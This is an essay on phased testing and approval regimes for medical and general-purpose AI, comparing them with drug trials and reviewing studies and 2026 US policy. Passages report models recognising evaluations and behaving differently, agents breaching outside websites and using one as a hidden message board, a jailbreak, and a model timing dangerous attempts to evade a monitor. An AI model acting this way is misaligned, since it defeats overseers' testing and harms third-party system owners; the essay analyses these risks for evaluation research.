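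This comes close to Spiegelhalter's phases, except that a product might never undergo a field test. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists a prospective study as only one of the options for clinical confirmation. Another is shadow deployment, in which the software runs on real patients but their doctors do not see the output, as in the Leeds test of 1971. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz observes that the agency has suggested this before but has been reluctant to do it in practice.

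### Europe and Britain

The European Union's device law also does not require a randomised trial for most software. Manufacturers must produce a clinical evaluation, which can draw on existing data, and an independent body checks most diagnostic software before it goes on sale. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* criticises regulators for giving little guidance on suitable methods. It also reports that in 2025 a language model was formally approved as a medical device for the first time. The product, Prof Valmed, answers doctors' questions by searching a curated database of guidelines and published research.

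The EU's AI Act adds further duties for high-risk systems, but these are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) applies device regulations from 2002. Since June 2025, these have required manufacturers to monitor devices more closely once they are in use, which strengthens Phase 4. The MHRA has also set up AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with companies on how to gather evidence for new kinds of AI device.

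### The missing first step with patients

Researchers had drawn up phases for medical tests long before Spiegelhalter did so for algorithms. A systematic review found 19 schemes published between 1978 and 2007. The best known, by Fryback and Thornbury in 1991, has six levels: the technical quality of a scan, its accuracy, its effect on doctors' thinking, the treatment they choose, the patient's health and the cost to society. Success at each level is necessary for success at the next, but does not guarantee it.

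The reviewers suggested that the drug phases became so familiar because strong regulation backs them, while no comparable rules had forced the schemes for tests to converge. No regulator enforces Spiegelhalter's scheme either. The reviewers also doubted that the phases have to follow in sequence, since in practice researchers go back and repeat earlier steps.

Park, Jackson and their IBM colleagues adapted the drug phases for medical AI in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (2020), published the same year as Spiegelhalter's article. They numbered the stages differently.

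| Kind of test | Spiegelhalter | Park and colleagues | Nearest stage for a drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored cases | Phase 1 | Phases 0 and 1 | Laboratory and animal tests |
| Set cases and simulated use | Phase 2 | Phases 1 and 2 | No close match |
| Small pilot in a real clinic | No separate phase | Phase 2 | Phases 1 and 2 |
| Controlled trial | Phase 3 | Phase 3 | Phase 3 |
| Monitoring in use | Phase 4 | Phase 4 | Phase 4 |

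The main fault in Spiegelhalter's comparison, shown in the third row, is that his Phase 1 is digital testing, which involves no patients. Researchers first give a new drug to only a small group of people, so that few are harmed if it proves unexpectedly toxic. An algorithm that followed his scheme exactly could go straight from test cases to a large trial, without first being used on a small number of closely watched patients.

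DECIDE-AI, a guideline from 2022, covers how researchers should report the first live use of an AI decision support system. Vasey (2023), in *Early development of decision support systems based on artificial intelligence*, describes how 151 experts from 18 countries voted on what to include, which resulted in a 27-item checklist. The guideline does not oblige companies to run such a study.

A short pilot can find faults before a long trial begins. In the London trial of the abdominal pain computer, the result was usually not ready in time, which a few weeks of live use would probably have revealed. Software also has an advantage over drugs because it can first be tested in a shadow deployment, which leaves patients' care unchanged, whereas any drug given to a patient may affect them.

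Utah is now trying a staged start of this kind. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that the state had approved a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments from a short list, without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

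The early stages limit the damage from a gross fault, but they can't rule out a rare one. If the physician finds no serious error in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by the usual 95% standard. That is 3% after 100 patients and 0.6% after 500. The pilot also has no control group, so if most patients' skin improves, nobody will know whether it would have improved as much after an ordinary visit or with no treatment.

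### Simulated cases and screened women

In October 2026 Microsoft published in Science a test of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses and check one another's work. The test used 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, turned into simulations in which the system or a physician could ask questions and order tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was 83% accurate, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system was 80% accurate and physicians 47%.

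*AI vs doctors* (Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy, 2025) criticized an earlier version of the test, in which MAI-DxO scored 85.5% and 21 generalist physicians scored 20%, because the physicians had no access to textbooks or colleagues. The criticism was fair, but it explains only part of the gap. In the new study, physicians without reference materials scored 22%, according to a Korean report on the launch by the journalist Park Jung-min (2026). Those with reference materials scored 14 points higher, still 47 points below MAI-DxO. Park also reports a more serious objection, that the physicians in the study were generalists, while a real hospital would send such cases to specialists or teams.

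This is strong Phase 2 evidence that the system can diagnose difficult cases when a simulation answers its questions. It does not show what happens when a doctor uses the system, the comparison that Park and colleagues recommend for tools meant to assist doctors. The simulation also did not establish any effect on patients' health, as EconoTimes notes in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Bean and colleagues' models did far worse once members of the public were asking the questions, which is a reason to wait for the study that Microsoft has arranged with a Boston hospital.

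A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening provides the kind of evidence that MAI-DxO lacks. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 106,000 women who were randomly assigned either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, and it helped radiologists spot suspicious areas.

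| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancer-free women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The main outcome was the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings (the last row), because these are often cancers that the screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers had set out to show only that AI was no worse, which they defined as ruling out a rate more than 20% higher, and the result narrowly met that standard.

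The improvement in detection is statistically more convincing (p = 0.031), but its benefit to the women is less certain. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while about 82 and 93 appeared between screenings. Randomisation should have put a similar number of cancers in each group, so most of the 76 extra cancers found with AI probably had counterparts in the other group that were still unnoticed two years later. Some would have become dangerous, and finding them early may save lives, though the trial did not measure deaths. Others might never have caused harm. The improvement also held for invasive cancers, which is encouraging because these are more likely to matter than cancers that have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

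### Updates, other hospitals and low-risk tools

The women in the Swedish trial joined in 2021 and 2022, and the results appeared in January 2026. Software can go through many versions in that time. Abulibdeh and colleagues, who want far more trials, accept that a version may be obsolete before its trial ends. Morley, Morton and colleagues, in *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021), write that researchers have traditionally used randomised trials for single interventions such as a drug, whereas an AI system may update itself and often deals with problems that have no agreed right answer. The philosophers Konstantin Genin and Thomas Grote, in *Randomized Controlled Trials in Medical AI* (2021), welcomed the calls for more and better trials but argued that such trials raise methodological problems that had received little discussion.

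The delay matters less when the trial tests a way of working more than a particular version of the software. If a newer program finds as many cancers on stored mammograms and raises no more false alarms, and radiologists use it in the same way, the Swedish result probably still applies. That can't be assumed if an update changes what the radiologist sees or lets the program clear women on its own, so such an update needs new evidence from practice. Park and colleagues concede that a system that keeps learning may need re-testing in several phases at once. A field test also can't be hurried when the outcome takes two years to appear, however fast the software changes.

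Even a good trial shows only what happened in the places that took part. *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI* notes that a system can succeed in one institution and fail in another because of differences in the patients, the finances or how staff use computers. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. They also cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which agreed with doctors' decisions only 33% of the time in Denmark. That is weaker evidence of failure, since doctors in different countries may reasonably prefer different treatments.

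Each hospital can repeat the digital test on its own records fairly cheaply, whereas repeating a full trial in every hospital would be impractical. Such a test could have revealed the sepsis program's flaws before staff relied on it. Morley and colleagues recommend testing first on held-back data, then on data from a different population, and then on new patients at several centres. Hospitals also need to compare their routines with those in the trial. For example, American radiologists usually read mammograms alone, so they have no second reading for an algorithm to replace.

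For many tools, a trial would cost more than its result is worth. The Royal Statistical Society's *RSS Evidence on Innovation in the NHS* (2026) calls for proportionate evaluation, depending on whether a product advises, recommends or decides. By that standard, a program that drafts a reminder letter needs much less evaluation than Utah's prescribing system. The society also considers one-off checks before release too limited, because performance and risks change in real use. Evidence of accuracy alone can be enough if a test identifies a well-defined condition for which doctors already have an effective treatment.

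Fixed minimum study sizes fit this principle badly. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose a prospective study of at least 500 people around the time of clearance and an outcome trial of at least 2,000 afterwards. At the Swedish rates, 2,000 women would have about three cancers between screenings, far too few to compare two methods. For a common outcome that changes a lot, 2,000 people might be more than enough.

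Deciding which tools are low-risk is also hard. The heart age calculator does little harm to any one user, but 2.9 million people used it in three days. If it wrongly reassured one in a thousand of them, it misled 2,900 people in those three days.

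## Drug-style approval for general-purpose AI

Spiegelhalter gave his lecture nearly four years before ChatGPT appeared, and the algorithms he discussed had defined tasks, such as diagnosing abdominal pain or predicting survival after surgery. A tester could say in advance what would count as a right answer and which people it should help. A general-purpose AI model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, may write a cover letter, repair a payroll program or advise on a rash, and its developer does not specify which of these tasks it is for.

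Spiegelhalter's scheme set out an order of tests but gave no one the power to keep a product off the market. Others have proposed that power, often under the name "an FDA for AI", and the two ideas are easy to confuse. Under his scheme alone, a developer could complete every phase and still release a model that did badly. The power to block a model doesn't depend on phased testing, since a government could block one that nobody had tested.

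### The case for a veto

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term "approval regulation" for a system in which the regulator makes a firm test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. A firm facing a strict regulator tests more than it otherwise would, and it follows the regulator's methods because it needs the regulator's consent. Drug companies also have a lasting reason to behave well, since they earn most from new products, which still need approval.

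The United States introduced drug approval in stages. A 1906 law let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but not block most of them before sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and Congress did not require proof that a drug works until 1962.

The lawyer Andrew Tutt proposed a specialist federal agency for algorithms in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), before chatbots were in wide use. The agency would set standards and keep unacceptably dangerous algorithms off the market until their makers had shown them to be safe. Criminal law and lawsuits mostly act after harm is done, and Tutt thought they would cope badly with complex algorithms, whose failures can be hard to foresee or to trace to anyone. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, extended the argument to general-purpose models in *Safe before sale* (2023). It proposed approval gates at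 which developers would have to show that their models were safe, instead of regulators having to show that they were dangerous.

The best argument for a veto is that it threatens a firm's revenue more than a fine does. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) points out that large technology firms can treat fines as a routine expense, whereas a drug company that fails to satisfy the regulator has nothing to sell. If a firm expects a model to earn $5 billion a year, it can absorb a $100 million fine, but every month without approval costs it over $400 million. The argument does not depend on drugs being a close match for AI. Governments also require licences in air travel, power generation and banking, as Anderljung and colleagues note in a passage quoted in AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA*.

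Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the conditions for such a system exist yet. A drug regulator knows what it is approving, because a molecule stays the same, and it knows where to look for harm, such as in the liver. A language model can become a different product when retrained on new data or connected to new software, and nobody has a settled list of the harms to look for. The regulator also has to see what firms are doing. American agencies employed over 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but there is no comparable oversight of AI developers.

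Even in medicine, regulators have less control over a product once it is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had committed to 85 follow-up studies, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

As Carpenter and Ezell say, none of this shows that approval cannot work for AI. Drug regulation took most of a century to develop, and they suggest that regulators could learn what a stricter system would need by starting with lighter rules, such as requirements to report test results. Drug law advanced partly through crises that the country was able to learn from. They concede that the main objection to a gradual approach for AI is that the worst accidents may be hard to recover from.

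### American measures in 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order on government review of the most advanced AI models. According to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, officials had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", but the order rules out any mandatory licence. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that agencies are to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities to determine which models the order covers. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days.

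Thirty days is enough for a good deal of digital testing and perhaps a short laboratory test, but not for most field trials. The order also lets developers decide whether to take part. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight, but Stopped at the Trailhead*, credits the order with laying the groundwork for a workable system but faults it for not making that system mandatory.

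Ten days later the government showed that it could stop a release without a licensing law. It used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not enforce this rule, so it shut the models down for everyone until July 1. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) took the episode as further evidence that companies and the public need a more stable system of regulation.

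The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that opposes drug-style approval for AI, thought this was worse. It objected that the government had relied on verbal evidence, with no reported expert evaluation, and that nobody knew what would make a model safe enough to release. A formal regime set up by Congress would at least have to publish its reasons and allow appeals. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the administration had still not released its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

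Some have supported the opposite arrangement, a compulsory test with no veto. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposal under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute observed that the agency's staff and tools would limit how effective such testing could be.

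Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, in which developers of advanced models would need approval before release and independent organisations would do the testing. A rival draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block dangerous models, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Neither was law in early December. Both would depend on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one.

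### Benchmarks, novices and programmers

General-purpose models get plenty of digital testing. Benchmarks test them on stored questions in law, medicine, programming and biology, and the government's classified hacking benchmark is also a digital test. Studies with people are much rarer, though there are a few good ones.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, is a study of the kind the laboratory phase calls for. Language models' high scores on biology benchmarks had raised the fear that they could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. The novices attempted practical tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence.

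Of the participants with language models, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without. Participants with the models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, but this difference too could be chance (p = 0.059). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

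The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn novices into competent virologists over one summer, but weak evidence that the models gave no help. So few people finished in either group that the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. The result also can't be extended to newer models or to users with some training. Laboratory trials are the last possible stage of testing for this kind of harm, because nobody would be allowed to run a field trial of whether AI helps real attackers.

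Researchers can run a field trial when the use is legitimate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Randomising tasks instead of people let METR compare each programmer's work with and without AI, which matters with only 16 programmers.

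| | Change in time when AI was allowed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | |
| Measured, early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Measured from August 2025, returning programmers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Measured from August 2025, new programmers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Even after doing the work, the programmers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but they believed it had taken about 80. A company that surveyed its staff would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one that ran the trial, which is a strong argument for Phase 3. The 19% figure should not be generalized far, because it came from a small group working on projects they knew unusually well, with tools that are now long out of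 date.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. The two estimates now suggested that AI saved time, but the confidence intervals for both included no effect. METR did not trust the estimates because programmers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to join the study, which paid less than the first, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI.

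Programmers kept some tasks out of the trial, which badly weakened the comparison. If AI halved the time for routine tasks and made no difference to the rest, a trial without the routine tasks would find no effect, even if the remaining tasks were perfectly randomised. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helped most, so the study likely understated the benefit. It was also hard to tell how long each task took when programmers ran several AI agents at once.

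Drug researchers have a partial answer to this problem. When patients will not go without treatment, a trial can compare the new drug with the existing one, and a software trial could compare a new model with the previous one. This trial would no longer measure how much AI helps compared with working without it, but a company choosing between models does not need to know that. Researchers could also draw tasks at random from a project's public list of open problems, so that programmers had less control over which tasks were included.

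The shutdown of Fable was a crude example of Phase 4 for a general-purpose model. According to the Cato Institute, another private company had reported a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards, and the public learned of it only through the press. Drug regulators routinely collect reports of problems with drugs.

### A product with no single use

Regulators approve a drug for the particular disease it was tested against. METR's trial covered one occupation and one kind of project. Its results don't show whether the same models help nurses or accountants, and no agency could commission a trial for everything people do with a chatbot.

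Approving each use separately would narrow the problem. A hospital supplier could seek approval for a model that summarises patients' notes, and the tester would again have a defined task, a user and an outcome. Doctors who prescribe approved drugs for unapproved purposes are trained, and patients can sue them. Nobody in that position stands between a general chatbot and a person who asks it about chest pain. Approval by use would also be difficult in practice, because the firms that build products on top of a model often know less about it than its developer and have fewer resources for testing, as Carpenter and Ezell note.

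A model's dangerous abilities are not confined to its approved uses. A model that can break into computer networks has that ability whether a bank or a school has licensed it. It therefore makes sense to test the model itself for hacking and weapons abilities, and to test each product for benefits and ordinary errors. The June order provides for model-level testing only for hacking.

### Models that recognise a test

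A drug acts the same way in a trial as it does after approval, but a language model may behave better in a test than elsewhere because it can pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly neat scenario. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognize tests, but not whether they then behave better. They showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human comparison group and 50% for guessing.

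An AI model that can recognise a test may not game it, but testers can no longer assume that its good behaviour in the test will carry over into use. Digital testing depends on that assumption. Drug researchers similarly hide which treatment patients are getting, because people who know what they are taking report different results.

Testers can respond by building their cases from real conversations or by examining the model's internal activity. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that was associated with recognising a test, and misbehaviour rose in some cases. Such methods are still developing. They can reduce the difference between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, but they do not prove that the difference is gone. Monitoring after release matters more for a model that might recognise a test than for a program such as the abdominal pain computer, which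 could not.

### Harm to outsiders, and harm before release

People in a drug trial have agreed to the risk, and the drug mostly affects those who take it. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that AI companies disclosed incidents in which agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) breached outside systems during testing, including government websites. The owners of those systems had not agreed to the risk. Irwin's *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (2026) describes an incident from May in which OpenAI's agents hacked a German website and used it as a message board for each other. OpenAI officials reportedly knew about it for weeks before it became public.

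A veto on release comes too late for such cases. Unlike a failed drug, which sits on a shelf, a model that never goes on sale can still act on other people's computers, and someone may steal it. Drug law offers a partial answer. An American company needs clearance before it first gives an experimental drug to people, well before it can sell one. The equivalent for AI would be to require clearance before a company lets a new model act on the open internet or uses it for its own work. The SAFE AI Act comes closest, because it would require tests before internal deployment as well as before release.

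The tests for such an approval must themselves be safe to run, which depends heavily on containing the model. The inspector must also know that the model exists. If company officials can keep a break-in quiet for weeks, a regulator that relies on the company's reports will often have out-of-date information.

### Failures too rare for a trial

Suppose a model fails catastrophically with probability p each time it runs. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

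(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three applies here, as it did to Utah's prescribing pilot. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million therefore takes about three million runs without a failure. If one failure occurs in n runs, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the tester needs about 4.7 million runs.

Testing a model on three million short questions at a cent each would cost $30,000, which is affordable, but three million long tasks at $100 each would cost $300 million. Even a test with no failures might not be reassuring, because a model that handles 100 million conversations a day and fails in one per million will fail 100 times a day.

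The formula also works only if the test runs resemble real use. A model that misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test, could pass 10,000 obvious tests. The rule of three would then put its failure rate below 0.03%, more than 30 times too low. Attackers also make real use differ from the tests, because they search for inputs that cause failure and repeat them.

Testing each layer of safeguards separately can reduce the number of runs needed. If a catastrophe requires both that the model attempts something dangerous and that a separate monitor misses it, 3,000 runs of each without a failure could bound each failure rate at one in a thousand. Multiplying the two bounds gives one in a million, using 6,000 runs instead of three million. Confidence that both bounds hold is about 90%, somewhat lower than for either alone, and the multiplication is valid only if the two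 failures are independent. The calculation would be worthless if the model attempted something dangerous precisely when it expected the monitor to miss it.

Drug trials cannot detect very rare harms either. If none of the 3,000 patients given a drug in a trial develops liver failure, the trial has ruled out only a rate above about one in 1,000. Regulators accept this because they can keep monitoring the drug after approval and withdraw it if cases appear. Developers can also release a model in stages, as Utah is doing with its prescribing system, starting with a few trusted users.

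Monitoring general-purpose models after release and withdrawing those that cause harm is probably the best approach available for most of the harms they cause. Bad medical advice, faulty code and many kinds of fraud occur one case at a time, so a regulator with good reports and the power to withdraw a model could act after the first few cases. But withdrawal works only while the developer controls the computers that run the model. Once a company has published a model's weights, the numbers that define it, anyone with a copy can keep using it. Withdrawal also helps little if the first failure is a catastrophe. In that case the regulator would have to refuse approval based on laboratory evidence like that of Hong and colleagues, before there is any record of the model in use.
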